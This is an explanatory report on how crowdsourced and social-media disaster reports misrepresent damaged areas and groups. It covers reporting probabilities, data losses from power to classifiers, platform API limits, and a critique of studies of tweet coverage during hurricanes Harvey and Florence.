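# Representational bias in crowdsourced and social-media disaster data used to allocate resources

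## Disaster data, allocation tools and what representational bias means

After a flood, storm or earthquake, emergency managers have to decide where to send crews, supplies and money before anyone has surveyed the damage. Some of their information in the first hours comes from residents, who post on social media, call city hotlines, submit alerts through traffic apps and mark damaged buildings on shared maps. One district may send dozens of reports about damage that would draw only a handful from another, and a dataset built from those reports then misstates where people need help. Representational bias is a systematic gap of this kind between a dataset and the population or area it should describe, so that some places or groups count for too much or too little. When an agency uses the data to rank districts or dispatch crews, this bias can send aid to the wrong places.

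### Where the data come from

Social-media posts contain text, photographs and sometimes a geotag (coordinates or a place label that a device or user attaches). In *Legal and ethical considerations for demand-driven data collection and AI-based analysis*, Gilga, Hochwarter and colleagues (2025) map hot spots of posts from 15 July 2021, during the Ahr Valley flood in Germany, which caused more than 200 casualties.

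Many North American cities also run a 311 system, a non-emergency line and app for reporting problems such as flooded streets. New York's received over 3 million requests in 2021. Hurricane Ida hit the city that September. Within about four hours, residents of 177 of the city's 2,221 census tracts (small statistical areas, typically of a few thousand people) had reported a flooded street, according to *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2024).

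Traffic apps such as Waze collect hazard reports, which drivers submit by pressing a button or speaking, and location data, which their phones send automatically. Public agencies can get Waze's feed, updated every two minutes, for free in exchange for data on road closures. The National Academies' *Data Integration, Sharing, and Management for Transportation Planning and Traffic Operations* (2025) describes how Kentucky's transport department combines the feed with other sources in dashboards, including one that covers flooding.

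In volunteer mapping, residents or remote helpers plot damage themselves. After two earthquakes struck Venezuela 39 seconds apart on 24 June 2026, residents set up websites where people could log collapsed buildings and list missing relatives. Reports from the most prominent site, Terremoto Venezuela, went onto a shared map that classed buildings as total losses, severely damaged or partly damaged. By the fourth day, the team had a dashboard showing residents' figures above the government's confirmed figures. This account comes from *When Nothing Was Clear, Venezuelans Built a Shared Map of the Damage* (Cox, 2026), written for Esri, a mapping-software vendor whose local distributor worked on the response.

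Privately owned sensors can collect data without anyone submitting a report. Google uses the accelerometers in Android phones as a network of small seismometers that can estimate an earthquake's epicentre and magnitude within seconds (Matias and Brandt, 2026, *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience*). Areas with few Android phones still contribute few readings.

Responders want these data mainly because they arrive quickly. Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies, and clouds blocked their view of Venezuela. Radar satellites can see through cloud, but their images take more work to prepare and interpret. Gilga and colleagues note that photographs from the ground often reach social media well before any image from above. Responders also want the fine spatial detail. A 311 call can concern a single blocked drain, and Florida's transport department finds Waze most useful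 on roads where it has no equipment of its own.

Residents can also fill gaps in official data. Lawrence (2026) reports in *FEMA said these Savannah neighborhoods were not flooding. Residents knew otherwise* that models from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) missed chronic neighbourhood flooding in Savannah, Georgia, and that the city turned to the affected communities for data. So skewed crowd data is rarely being compared with a complete official record.

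### Four kinds of allocation tool

An allocation tool is software that ranks areas, predicts need or assigns crews and supplies, whether it decides or only advises. Four kinds recur, and some have been adopted much more than others.

The simplest tool ranks areas by their number of reports. NYC Comptroller's *Is New York City Ready for Rain?* (2024) describes a related tool that also uses other data. It is a dashboard that staff at New York's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP), which runs the sewers, use to decide where to deploy emergency crews. The dashboard combines 311 flooding complaints, reports from other agencies, flood sensors, traffic cameras and posts with known locations from X, Facebook and Snapchat.

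NYC DEP also schedules routine inspections of the city's 150,000 catch basins (street drains) based on their cleaning history and 311 complaints, and visits each one at least once every three years, according to its *DEP Flooding 101 Presentation*. That minimum keeps a street on the schedule even if nobody there calls, but a call gets a much faster response. The agency now resolves catch-basin and street-flooding complaints within three days of a 311 request, according to NYC DEP's *Mayor Mamdani Invests 108 Million to Improve Sewer Performance* (2026).

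Reports can influence where money goes as well as where crews are sent. New York City (2025) told residents that their damage reports might help determine whether to seek disaster assistance for their neighbourhoods from the federal Small Business Administration.

Some software estimates damage by classifying what a photograph or message shows. CLARKE, an image tool in operational use, grades damage to individual buildings and roads from drone footage. A team at Texas A&M University trained it on images of more than 21,000 homes from ten disasters, and they say it completes an assessment in minutes instead of 18 to 24 hours. Responders used it in Florida and Pennsylvania after hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, and by November 2026 the team had trained 125 people from 63 agencies, according to Texas A&M (2026).

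FEMA officials say in GovCIO Media's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response* that aerial imagery helps them decide where to prioritise resources and send search-and-rescue teams. The agency aims to assess damage within 72 hours, but FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*, a catalogue entry updated in July 2025, still describes this capability as under development. NASCIO (2026) reports that Washington State officials similarly ran AI on satellite images, water-depth estimates, building outlines and agency records to prioritise personnel and equipment during flooding. Although someone still has to choose where drones fly, none of these image systems depends on reports from residents.

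Software that reads posts is less developed. Another Texas A&M group has adapted a large language model to sort crisis posts by event type, informativeness and the kind of humanitarian information they contain. As of November 2026, nobody had deployed it in an active disaster, according to Texas A&M's *Researchers develop AI tool to improve crisis communication* (2026).

**Predicting future requests.** A predictive tool uses early reports, or data from before the disaster, to forecast where calls for help will come from. Agostini and colleagues did this retrospectively for Ida, fitting a model to roughly the first four hours of street-flood reports and predicting which tracts would report over the following days. Researchers at North Carolina State University built a model that uses census and flood-insurance data, rather than crowdsourced reports, to predict which tracts will have the most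 people in need of rescue in the first 48 to 72 hours after a hurricane (NC State, *New Tool Helps Responders ID Highest-Risk Areas for Post-Hurricane Rescue Efforts*, 2026). Both are research models. The nearest product in public use is probably Google's forecasting of urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead, which uses Groundsource, a dataset the company built from millions of public reports. However, it predicts flooding rather than who will ask for help.

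**Assigning crews by optimisation.** An optimiser goes a step further and proposes the dispatch itself. In a simple version, it searches for the assignment of crews that makes the sum

n₁d₁ + n₂d₂ + … + nₖdₖ

as small as possible, where nᵢ is the estimated need in area i and dᵢ is the delay before a crew gets there. The number of crews and the travel times limit the choice. If the estimates nᵢ come from reports, an area that sends few of them carries little weight in the sum.

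Such a tool is appealing when calls far outnumber crews. During one storm in autumn 2025, DEP received more than 800 flooding calls in two hours and had 38 crews in position, its commissioner said in CBS News' *NYC has seen its 4 most intense storms*. But there is little evidence that agencies use crew optimisation, so it seems safest to treat it as a research method for now. *Roadmap Toward Responsible AI in Crisis Resilience and Management* (Lee, Comes and colleagues, 2026) mentions models for rapid relief logistics among the uses of AI with distributive consequences, but names no agency that dispatches crews with one. It adds that developers design current models to maximise efficiency and effectiveness for crisis managers, and that the field has yet to formalise equity in a way a model could use.

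### Representational bias and other errors

A skewed dataset is only one of the problems that can arise between an event and a decision, and the remedies differ. Paulus, Fathi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Interplay of Data and Cognitive Bias in Crisis Information Management*, describe representational bias as a systematic deviation of a dataset from the phenomenon it should represent. In their example, from the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak in Sierra Leone, the areas with officially reported cases matched the areas with mobile-phone coverage. A map of those cases could mislead even if every case were genuine, because areas with no reported cases might have had Ebola but no phone coverage.

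False reports are the opposite failure. Waze users, for example, sometimes report crashes that did not happen. Such reports are hard to count, as DEP's records of sewer backup complaints illustrate. When a resident calls about a backup, a crew opens the nearby manholes and logs the complaint as confirmed if the wastewater is higher than expected. Over fiscal years 2021 to 2025, the agency received an average of 11,775 such complaints a year and confirmed 2,638 of them, or about 22%, according to NYC DEP's *State of the Sewers 2025* (2025). The other 78% were not necessarily false, since the water may have drained before the crew arrived or the blockage may have been in the caller's own pipe.

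Measurement error occurs when a report describes a real event inaccurately or imprecisely. For example, a driver might see heavy traffic and report a stalled vehicle, or a post about a flooded village might name only the nearest city. Random errors make a map less accurate without favouring any group. Errors that run in one direction can become representational bias, for instance if vague place labels repeatedly assign rural damage to towns.

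Cognitive bias is in the person reading the data. For example, confirmation bias, the tendency to look for information that supports an existing belief, can lead an analyst to discard a good report. Representational bias is in the dataset, so even a careful analyst without this tendency would still get the wrong answer if the data left out half the city. The two biases can also reinforce each other, which Paulus and colleagues examined in an experiment with crisis professionals.

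### Need, reports and silence

Need, in what follows, means the real amount of damage or distress in an area, whether or not anyone reported it. The reporting probability, written ψ (psi), is the chance that an event which really happened produces at least one usable report within a given period. Together they give the basic identity:

expected reports = need × reporting probability

The identity counts each incident once, however many people call about it, and excludes false reports. Under-reporting means ψ is below one. If ψ were the same everywhere, under-reporting would shrink all the counts by the same proportion and would not change the expected ranking of districts. When ψ differs between districts, that ranking can change.

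Suppose District A reports 50 flooded homes and District B reports 10. An analyst knows that half of A's flooded homes send a report but knows nothing about reporting in B. At least two explanations fit B's count equally well.

| | Flooded homes | Reporting probability | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| District A | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| District B, if damage is light | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| District B, if reporting is low | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |

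B needs a fifth as much help as A if damage there is light, but just as much if reporting is low. More reports of the same kind would not show which is the case, because the count reflects only the product of damage and the reporting rate.

Ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what happened, for example from inspections or sensors, would settle the question. It is scarce early in a disaster, and agencies often collect it in the wrong places for this purpose. DEP's sewer crews, for instance, inspect where somebody has complained. Their findings help weed out doubtful reports but don't cover backups that nobody reported.

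Statisticians call data of this type positive-unlabelled. A report confirms an event, while the absence of a report does not show that nothing happened. Agostini and colleagues write this down for floods with two assumptions about each census tract:

Pr(report | flood) = ψ  
Pr(report | no flood) = 0

The second line rules out false reports, a simplification that the sewer figures suggest would be risky for some kinds of complaint. With both lines in place, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a silent tract flooded anyway. If p is the chance of a flood before any reports come in, then

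Pr(flood | no report) = p(1 − ψ) / (1 − pψ)

If p = 0.5, silence lowers the chance of a flood to about 9% in a tract where ψ is 0.9, but only to about 47% in a tract where ψ is 0.1, so the analyst learns almost nothing from silence in the second tract. A tool that treats both tracts as dry makes a much larger mistake in the second. In practice the analyst knows neither p nor ψ, and needs a further assumption to separate them using the reports.

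### Reporting probability and reporting rate

The reporting rate, λ (lambda), is the number of reports per unit of time that an existing incident attracts. Unlike the reporting probability, it does not depend on how long an agency waits. Researchers use these terms loosely. Agostini and colleagues, for example, call ψ a "reporting rate" although it is a probability.

Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, who estimate λ for different neighbourhoods of New York and Chicago, assume that reports about an open incident arrive at random moments but at a steady average rate. This is a Poisson process. The number of reports in a period of length t then has mean λt, and the average delay before the first report is 1/λ. The chance of no report at all in that period is exp(−λt), which gives the link between the two quantities:

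ψ = 1 − exp(−λt)

If a flooded street attracts 0.3 reports an hour in one neighbourhood and 0.1 in another, the average delay before anyone reports it is 3 hours 20 minutes in the first neighbourhood and 10 hours in the second.

| Hours since the flood | ψ when λ = 0.3 | ψ when λ = 0.1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 1.1 |

In the first hour, when dispatchers may be making their most urgent choices, one neighbourhood appears to have almost three times as many flooded streets as the other. After a day, the two look nearly alike, but only if the tool counts each flooded street once. If it counts every call, including duplicates, the expected number of reports is need × λt, where λ is the rate of reports per flooded street and t is the time elapsed. The threefold gap then persists for streets that stay flooded equally long.

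The formula holds only when reports arrive randomly at a steady rate. In a disaster that rate changes, as calls surge when the rain peaks and stop when the power fails. Liu and colleagues add a term to their model for the extra probability that an incident draws no reports during the observation period. If everyone has left a street before the water arrives, or the street has no phone signal throughout the disaster, ψ can level off well below one however long the agency waits.

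## Where people and places drop out between the event and the dataset

The reporting probability ψ combines several steps into one number. A flooded household can appear in a social-media dataset only if it has power, a signal, a working device and an account, and if somebody there decides to post. The post must be in a language the software handles and give some clue to where the house is. Whoever compiles the dataset must then be able to get the post from the platform, find it with a keyword search and classify it correctly.

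As with ψ, a step can change the expected ranking of districts only if it loses a larger share in some districts than in others. Researchers have mostly measured the total loss at a step, which is easier, so their figures are better evidence of how much data is lost than of who is missing.

### From the flood to a post

Some households cannot send reports because they lose power or have no signal. The match between phone coverage and reported Ebola cases in Sierra Leone hints at this problem, but Paulus and colleagues show the match only by setting two maps side by side, which gives no estimate of how many cases went unreported. Part of the match could also have nothing to do with missing reports, since phone companies build masts where many people live and a contagious disease tends to spread there too. In a flood, the number of households unable to report can grow by the hour as batteries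 run down and masts fail.

People without a phone drop out next, and Paulus and colleagues warn that in poorer countries these may be the most vulnerable groups. A collection of posts can't show how many people are missing for this reason, because everyone in it had a device. *TBCOV* (Imran, Qazi and Ofli, 2021) describes 2.01 billion tweets about COVID-19 from February 2020 to March 2021. The tweets could be used to identify the dominant type of device in each country (Android in 103 of 217, Apple in 97), but not to count the people who had no device.

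The collection gives a rough idea of who used the platform. Imran and colleagues guessed users' gender from their first names and counted 19.6 million women and 26.9 million men, so women held 42% of the accounts they could classify. Women also wrote 42% of those accounts' tweets, which suggests the gap came from who had an active account rather than how often they posted. The guesses are uncertain, though. The software learned from names in the Latin alphabet, and an outside estimate that Imran and colleagues quote puts women at only 30% of Twitter's daily users. Income probably matters too. *Spatial biases in crowdsourced data* (Fan, Esparza and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research in which low-income people had fewer opportunities to use social media.

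Many people with accounts still post nothing, or post about something other than their own needs. *DisImpact* (Yao, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) sorted Reddit, TikTok and YouTube posts about the 2024 Atlantic hurricanes and the January 2025 Los Angeles wildfires into categories of impact. Requests for essentials such as water, food or shelter were the main subject of fewer than 5% of hurricane posts on every platform, and of fewer than 1% of wildfire posts. These are shares of posts, so they don't show how many households in need stayed silent.

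### Language

About half of the tweets in TBCOV are in English, although Imran and colleagues searched with more than 800 keywords in several languages and collected tweets in 67 languages. To find place names, they used a dedicated model for each of the five most common languages (English, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian) and one shared model for the other 62. They note that dedicated models usually perform better. So if our household posts in Arabic, the model used to find its street name is probably weaker.

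*Social media for managing disasters triggered by natural hazards* (Gopal, Prabha and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 250 studies published between 2010 and 2023 and found that only 15, or 6%, used data in a regional language relevant to the disaster. The true share may be higher, because the review covered only publications in English.

### Finding the house

A dispatcher can do little with a post about a flooded kitchen without knowing where the kitchen is. Early studies found that very few tweets carried a precise location. Fan and colleagues quote a 2010 figure of 0.42% with exact coordinates and a 2013 figure of 1 to 1.5% with a city or neighbourhood. Both figures are now out of date. In June 2019 Twitter announced that it would stop letting users attach precise coordinates (Kruspe, Rode-Hasinger and colleagues, 2021, *Changes in Twitter geolocations*).

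Four kinds of evidence can still place a tweet. The shares in the table come from TBCOV, which starts after that change.

| Evidence | Share of tweets | What it records | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 0.14% | A point from the phone or from another app | The post may concern somewhere else |
| Place label | 2.6% | A place the user picks from a list | Usually no finer than a city |
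| Profile location | 64% | Whatever the user typed into the profile | May be invented, out of date or far from the user |
| Place name in the text | 26% | A place the user mentions | Ambiguous names, or places the user is only discussing |

Coordinates can mislead, even though they look like the most exact location data. Even before the 2019 change, most tweets with coordinates came from Instagram, according to Kruspe and colleagues. Instagram lets users choose a location anywhere in the world and then passes on a point inside it, so the coordinates may not show where the user was. A genuine satellite fix shows where the user was, but the post may be about somewhere else. If our household has fled to a school gymnasium and posts about its house from there, the fix marks the gymnasium.

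Place labels are more useful for comparing cities than for locating people within them. Twitter offered users a list of places within about 200 metres, ranging from a shop to a country. Most users picked a city, and only 1 to 2% of labels named a specific point such as a building. Some labels cover thousands of square kilometres. When Imran and colleagues could not resolve such a label by its name, they used the midpoint of the area, which might be far from the flood.

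Profile locations are by far the most plentiful, and Imran and colleagues matched 88% of them to a real place. They relied mainly on profiles to assign tweets to countries, states, counties and cities, and used coordinates only when the profile yielded no location. This works tolerably for comparing countries in a pandemic. In a flood, it would assign an evacuee's posts to their home town, which helps if a post is about the house but not if the evacuee needs food at a shelter.

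Of the four, only place names in the text can show a responder which place the post is about. A recogniser picks out these names, and a geocoder then looks them up in a database such as OpenStreetMap and returns a location. The recogniser may miss a local nickname, and the geocoder may choose the wrong town when several share a name or find nothing because nobody has mapped the settlement.

The 26% in TBCOV is probably higher than the share of ordinary posts that mention a place. Many of the search terms paired a country's name with "Coronavirus", so the search favoured tweets that mentioned places. Kruspe and colleagues ran a recogniser on a week of general tweets from August 2021 and found a place name in about 6% of them.

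The share of posts that can be located varies widely across newer platforms. The next table gives the percentages that Yao and colleagues could locate in DisImpact, first from location data attached to the post and then, for posts without it, from the text.

| | Attached, hurricanes | Attached, wildfires | Text, hurricanes | Text, wildfires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0% | 0% | 19% | 39% |
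| TikTok | 38% | 24% | 21% | 41% |
| YouTube | 14% | 8% | 31% | 47% |

TikTok's large apparent improvement on Twitter needs two qualifications. The percentages for TikTok and Reddit appear to leave out posts that fitted none of the impact categories, and TikTok's 38% falls to 29% across all relevant hurricane posts. More seriously, Yao and colleagues mapped posts only to US states, which is too coarse for ranking districts within a city such as Tampa.

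Photographs and videos rarely supply the missing locations. Platforms often strip location data from them on upload, and most apps leave location off unless the user turns it on, according to *Leveraging Social Media Data and Artificial Intelligence for Improving Earthquake Response Efforts* (2025).

### Getting the post from the platform

Even a clear post with a precise location is left out if the people compiling the dataset can't obtain it. They normally collect posts through an application programming interface (API), which lets software request data from a platform. For years they mostly used Twitter's. About 95% of the studies that Gopal and colleagues reviewed relied on Twitter, although the review's search terms included the word "Twitter", which inflated the share.

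Until early 2023, anyone could collect up to two million recent tweets a month for free, and research institutions could search the whole archive for free. The basic paid tier that followed gave researchers 15,000 tweets a month for $200, according to *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023). Duong's *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the company, now called X, had replaced its $200 and $5,000 monthly plans with charges based on use. X caps these plans at 3 million posts a month, and anyone who needs more must get an enterprise contract. X has kept free access for "for-good public utility apps", according to Roboin's *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (2026). That category might include some public warning services.

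The restrictions have affected emergency managers as well as academics, according to *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025). *Extracting Disaster Impacts and Impact Related Locations in Social Media Posts* (2025) notes that some researchers still use X data. However, much of the standard data is old. In *MASH*, Yao, Murzakhmetov and colleagues (2025) list eight earlier hurricane datasets, none of which covers a storm after 2019.

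Old collections also decay because many platforms let researchers share only post IDs, and anyone who wants the text must request it again through the API. This has become prohibitively expensive on X, according to *I'm in the Bluesky Tonight* (2024), a study of Bluesky, a newer network whose API is open to developers.

MASH is an attempt to move beyond Twitter. It contains 59,607 posts about hurricanes Helene and Milton from September to November 2024, of which 47,915 come from TikTok, 9,928 from Reddit and 1,764 from YouTube. It excludes X because of the cost, and it also excludes TikTok and YouTube videos of five minutes or longer. Four-fifths of the collection is therefore short TikTok videos, and a household that posted only on X or Facebook is absent. DisImpact, from largely the same team, adds the Los Angeles fires and has the same gaps.

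Platforms' official research APIs also miss posts. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, ran automated accounts that scrolled through TikTok and Instagram around two elections, recorded the posts that appeared, and then looked for them through the APIs. They could retrieve about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram posts. Much of the Instagram loss came from a rule that limited full access to posts from accounts with at least 25,000 followers, which would exclude nearly every private household. Meta, which owns Instagram, cut the threshold to 1,000 in November 2024 and to 100 a year later. The current rule would exclude only 2.5% of posts in Bekavac and Mayer's sample. But the sample consisted of posts that Instagram had recommended, and flooded households probably have fewer followers than the accounts that posted them.

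TikTok's research API has no follower threshold, but it excludes users under 18 and omits some other posts for no evident reason. In *TikTok's Research API* (2025), researchers could not at first retrieve data for 70,239 of about 260,000 posts. About 36% of the missing posts were not public. The remaining 45,000 or so, 17% of the sample, were public, but the API failed to return them.

In the first hours of a flood, delay matters as much as coverage. New TikTok videos can take up to 48 hours to appear in the research API, and posts from new Facebook and Instagram accounts can take up to four days. Live streams and Instagram's disappearing Stories never appear. These tools are therefore much more useful for studies written months later than for rescue work.

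### Keyword filters and classifiers

Around 70% of the studies in Gopal and colleagues' review collected posts by keyword. This misses people who describe the damage without naming the disaster. To build the MASH dataset, Yao and colleagues searched for "Hurricane", "Hurricane Helene" and "Hurricane Milton". A post saying "water up to the windows, grandmother upstairs" contains none of these terms, and one using the Spanish word "huracán" might not match either.

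A keyword search for hurricane posts also returns posts about the Miami Hurricanes football team, so some researchers exclude posts that contain certain words. Gopal and colleagues tested about 56 such terms, related to elections, music, markets and emotions, on 1,000 tweets from India. The terms removed about 80% of the irrelevant tweets but also about 20% of the relevant ones. Only about 2% of the studies they reviewed had checked what their own exclusions removed.

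Software then has to recognise what the surviving posts are about. Yao and colleagues tested three small open models on MASH without giving them any examples to learn from. The best one was right 82% of the time about whether a post contained a request. But only about 20% of the posts in MASH contain one. If the test posts had the same mix, a program that always answered "no" would have been right 80% of the time while missing every request.

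Larger models do much better. Yao and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the dataset itself, and on a sample of 1,500 posts its labels for requests matched the majority view of three human checkers in 98 to 99% of cases. The checkers were verifying labels the model had already assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree. Even so, an agency that runs a small model on its own computers could miss many requests.

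A high average score can also hide uneven errors. If posts in a local dialect make up 1% of the test, a model can misread most of them and its overall score barely changes. Yao and colleagues break down their results by category and platform, so it is unclear whether mistakes are more common in posts from particular regions or by speakers of particular languages or dialects. Place-name recognisers can have the same problem. An agency would need to test both kinds of tool on posts from its own districts before assuming that they lose the same share of posts everywhere.

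The definition of a category can matter more than the model's accuracy. MASH and DisImpact seem to start from the same raw hurricane posts, since their counts for each platform are identical. In MASH, a post can have several labels, and about 20% of posts are labeled as requests. In DisImpact, each post gets only its dominant label, and about 4% fall into the nearest category, requests for essential supplies. A tool that ranks areas by calls for help would count about five times as many with MASH's labels.

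### How the losses multiply

Small differences at each step can add up to a large one. The following example uses invented districts and numbers. Each figure is the share of flooded households that get through a step, out of those that got through all the earlier steps. For simplicity, the example merges some steps and ignores losses from language and platform access.

| Step | District A | District B | A divided by B |
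|---|---|---|---|
| Has power and a signal | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Has a device and uses the platform | 0.4 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| Decides to post | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.25 |
| Gives a usable location | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.67 |
| Passes the keyword filter and classifier | 0.9 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| **All steps** | **0.0162** | **0.0027** | **6** |

No single step favours A by more than 1.7 to 1, but together the steps make a flooded household in A six times as likely to reach the dataset as one in the other district. Fixing one step would only partly close this gap. If software could correctly locate every post in both districts, a flooded household in A would still be 3.6 times as likely to reach the dataset.

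The multiplication is valid only because each share applies to the households remaining after the previous step. Real figures are seldom measured that way. A survey might show that 25% of all residents in B use the platform, but households that still have power may be richer than average and use it more. Multiplying the survey figure by the share with power would then exaggerate the loss.

The totals are also small enough for chance to matter. Suppose 300 households flood in each district and each one's report gets through or fails independently of the others. A would produce about five usable posts on average and B fewer than one, with a 44% chance that B produces none.

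## How unevenly social media covers affected areas and groups

That example fixed the number of flooded households in each district. In real districts, researchers can count the posts in a dataset but rarely know how many households needed to send one, so they compare the count with a number that is easier to find, such as the number of residents. The number they choose can change or even reverse their conclusion about which districts are underrepresented.

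### Choosing a denominator

Suppose a storm hits a city centre and a suburb, again with invented numbers.

| | Centre | Suburb |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Damaged homes | 50 | 1,000 |
| All posts during the storm | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts about the storm | 100 | 250 |
| **Storm posts per 1,000 residents** | 10 | 5 |
| **Storm posts per damaged home** | 2 | 0.25 |
| **Storm posts as a share of all posts** | 2% | 2.5% |

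The suburb has more storm posts in total, but the centre has twice as many per resident and eight times as many per damaged home. Storm posts make up a slightly larger share of all posts in the suburb than in the centre.

For an agency deciding where to send crews, the most useful measure is the number of posts per damaged home, which comes closest to the reporting probability ψ. The match isn't exact because one home can attract several posts. Calculating the measure also requires ground truth about the damage.

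Posts per resident is a popular measure because it needs only census data besides the posts, but a low rate can mean either that an area had little damage or that people there posted little about the damage. The census also counts people where they live, so the rate is inflated in places with many commuters or visitors.

Dividing disaster posts by all posts adjusts for how many people use the platform, so the measure can show which users write about a disaster but hides gaps in who uses the platform. If only 20 people in a poor county use Twitter and they write only about the flood, the county gets the highest possible score, even though thousands of its residents are missing from the data.

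Many researchers then turn to regression, which estimates the influence of several factors at once. A simple version is

posts per resident = a + b₁ × damage + b₂ × income + error

Here b₂ is the estimated difference in posts per resident between two areas with the same damage whose incomes differ by one unit. If b₂ is above zero, richer areas post more per resident for the same damage. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the accuracy of the damage data.

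### More tweets about larger places, but fewer per resident

Fan and colleagues measured how much Twitter users wrote about 84 of Houston's "super-neighbourhoods" (districts the city uses for local planning) during Hurricane Harvey in 2017, and about 57 North Carolina cities during Hurricane Florence in 2018. They collected about 2 million tweets from users whose profile or geotag put them in the affected areas. Because so few tweets carry coordinates, they matched tweets to places by searching the text for district or city names. For Houston, they also searched for major buildings and roads, such as the Galleria mall and State Highway 6.

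They call the result "social media attention", which is different from a count of residents' reports. One of their example tweets is a request for night-shift volunteers at a shelter in a downtown Houston convention centre, and it contains no information for a dispatcher about flood damage downtown. Retweets made up roughly three-quarters of the Houston total and more than four-fifths of the North Carolina total, so one widely shared message could greatly increase a district's count.

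Fan and colleagues then fitted a power law, in which the number of tweets about an area is proportional to its population raised to an exponent β. If β is 1, doubling the population doubles the tweets, and if β is lower, tweets grow more slowly than population. The table gives their exponents and, calculated from those, the factor by which tweets would increase if an area's population were ten times as large.

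| | β, Houston | Tweets at ten times the population | β, North Carolina | Tweets at ten times the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets | 0.67 | 4.7 times | 0.78 | 6.0 times |
| Retweets | 0.91 | 8.1 times | 1.00 | 10 times |
| Replies | 0.60 | 4.0 times | 0.67 | 4.7 times |
| Quotes | 0.66 | 4.6 times | 0.65 | 4.5 times |
| All tweets | 0.86 | 7.2 times | 0.93 | 8.5 times |

Fan and colleagues conclude that attention concentrates in populous areas, which is true of total tweets, but their scaling exponents imply that these areas get fewer tweets per resident. A Houston district with ten times the population of another would get 7.2 times the tweets, or about 28% fewer per resident. In North Carolina, the same population difference would mean about 15% fewer. The shortfall is larger for original tweets, which are probably closer to first-hand reports, at 53% in Houston and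 40% in North Carolina. Retweets make up much of the difference, because people seem to share messages about large places more readily.

So a tool that ranked areas by their number of tweets would put populous districts at the top. This may be reasonable, because damage claims also rose strongly with population in both storms, and a district with more flooded homes should usually get more crews. The ranking becomes unfair if small districts get fewer tweets per damaged home, and an exponent for population cannot show whether they do.

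The per-resident result is also less certain than it looks. It depends on the exponent being below 1. Fan and colleagues report that every exponent is statistically significant, but that normally means it differs from zero, and an exponent of 0.93 estimated from 57 cities might not be distinguishable from 1. Some areas also had no matching tweets, and these are the areas an agency would most want to know about. Zero has no logarithm, so a fit on a logarithmic scale has to drop these areas or adjust their counts.

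### A weak test for income and race

The more contentious finding is that attention was "independent" of income, minority share, education, language and unemployment. Fan and colleagues tested this by comparing the average of each measure in areas with more than 300 tweets and areas with fewer. None of the differences was statistically significant.

| Average across areas | Houston, high attention | Houston, low attention | North Carolina, high attention | North Carolina, low attention |
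|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | $63,459 | $52,255 | $71,966 | $55,978 |
| Minority share | 71.2% | 80.0% | 23.3% | 19.3% |
| Unemployment | 7.5% | 8.1% | 5.3% | 5.6% |

The income gaps are large, and in both storms the richer group got more attention. But with only 84 and 57 areas, even a large gap may not be statistically significant. By a rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations, the Houston income gap is about 1.9 standard errors, the Houston minority gap about 1.8, and the North Carolina income gap about 1.6. The usual threshold for significance is about 2. The income gaps fall just short of it, but this doesn't show that attention is unrelated to income.

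The cut-off further weakens the test because it treats a district with 301 tweets the same as one with more than 3,000. It also sorts areas largely by size, because the number of tweets depends so heavily on population. The test therefore comes close to comparing the wealth of big and small districts. It would be more useful to test whether a poor district gets fewer tweets than a rich one of the same size. Fan and colleagues avoided putting all the social variables into one regression because the variables overlap, but they could have run a separate regression for each one alongside population.

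Before the analysis, the study excluded areas with too few geotagged tweets. If poor areas were more likely to have very few, this step would have removed some of the evidence for the gap the study was testing.

Their measure of damage has a similar weakness. It counts claims filed with FEMA, so it misses damage for which nobody files a claim. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 damaged homes. In the richer one, 800 households file claims and the district gets 160 tweets. In the poorer one, 500 file and the district gets 100 tweets. Both have 0.2 tweets per claim, so coverage looks equal, although the richer district has 60% more tweets per damaged home. The published claim figures also contain an error. Fan and colleagues give averages of about 3,000 claims for high-attention areas in Houston and 800 for low-attention ones, but an average of 626 for all areas together, which is lower than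 both.

### Studies that find a social gap

Other researchers have found that better-off places tweet more, including during Hurricane Harvey. In *Social and geographical disparities in Twitter use during Hurricane Harvey*, Zou, Lam and colleagues compared 76 counties in Texas and Louisiana. They started from a random 1% sample of all tweets and located them by geotag or, much more often, by the user's profile. For each county, they counted the tweets containing "hurricane", "Harvey", "flood" or "storm", removed those that mentioned only the later Hurricane Irma, and divided the result by an estimate of all the county's tweets.

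They then ran regressions with 17 candidate variables, including rainfall, wind and household income. Over the whole period, a county one standard deviation above average in income had a disaster share about 0.36 standard deviations higher, with rainfall, wind and the share of young adults held constant. The corresponding figure for rainfall was almost the same, at 0.37. While the storm was over land and people most needed help, the disaster share was lower in counties with more mobile homes, more households headed by women and more homes without a telephone.

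The overall pattern is more reliable than the particular variables Zou and colleagues identified. They used stepwise regression, which keeps whichever variables fit best. With 17 overlapping candidates and 76 counties, slightly different data could easily have produced a different list. But their measure already adjusts for how many people in a county use Twitter, so the gap they found is in addition to any gap in who has an account. They also dropped counties with fewer than 50 background tweets, which probably made the gap look smaller.

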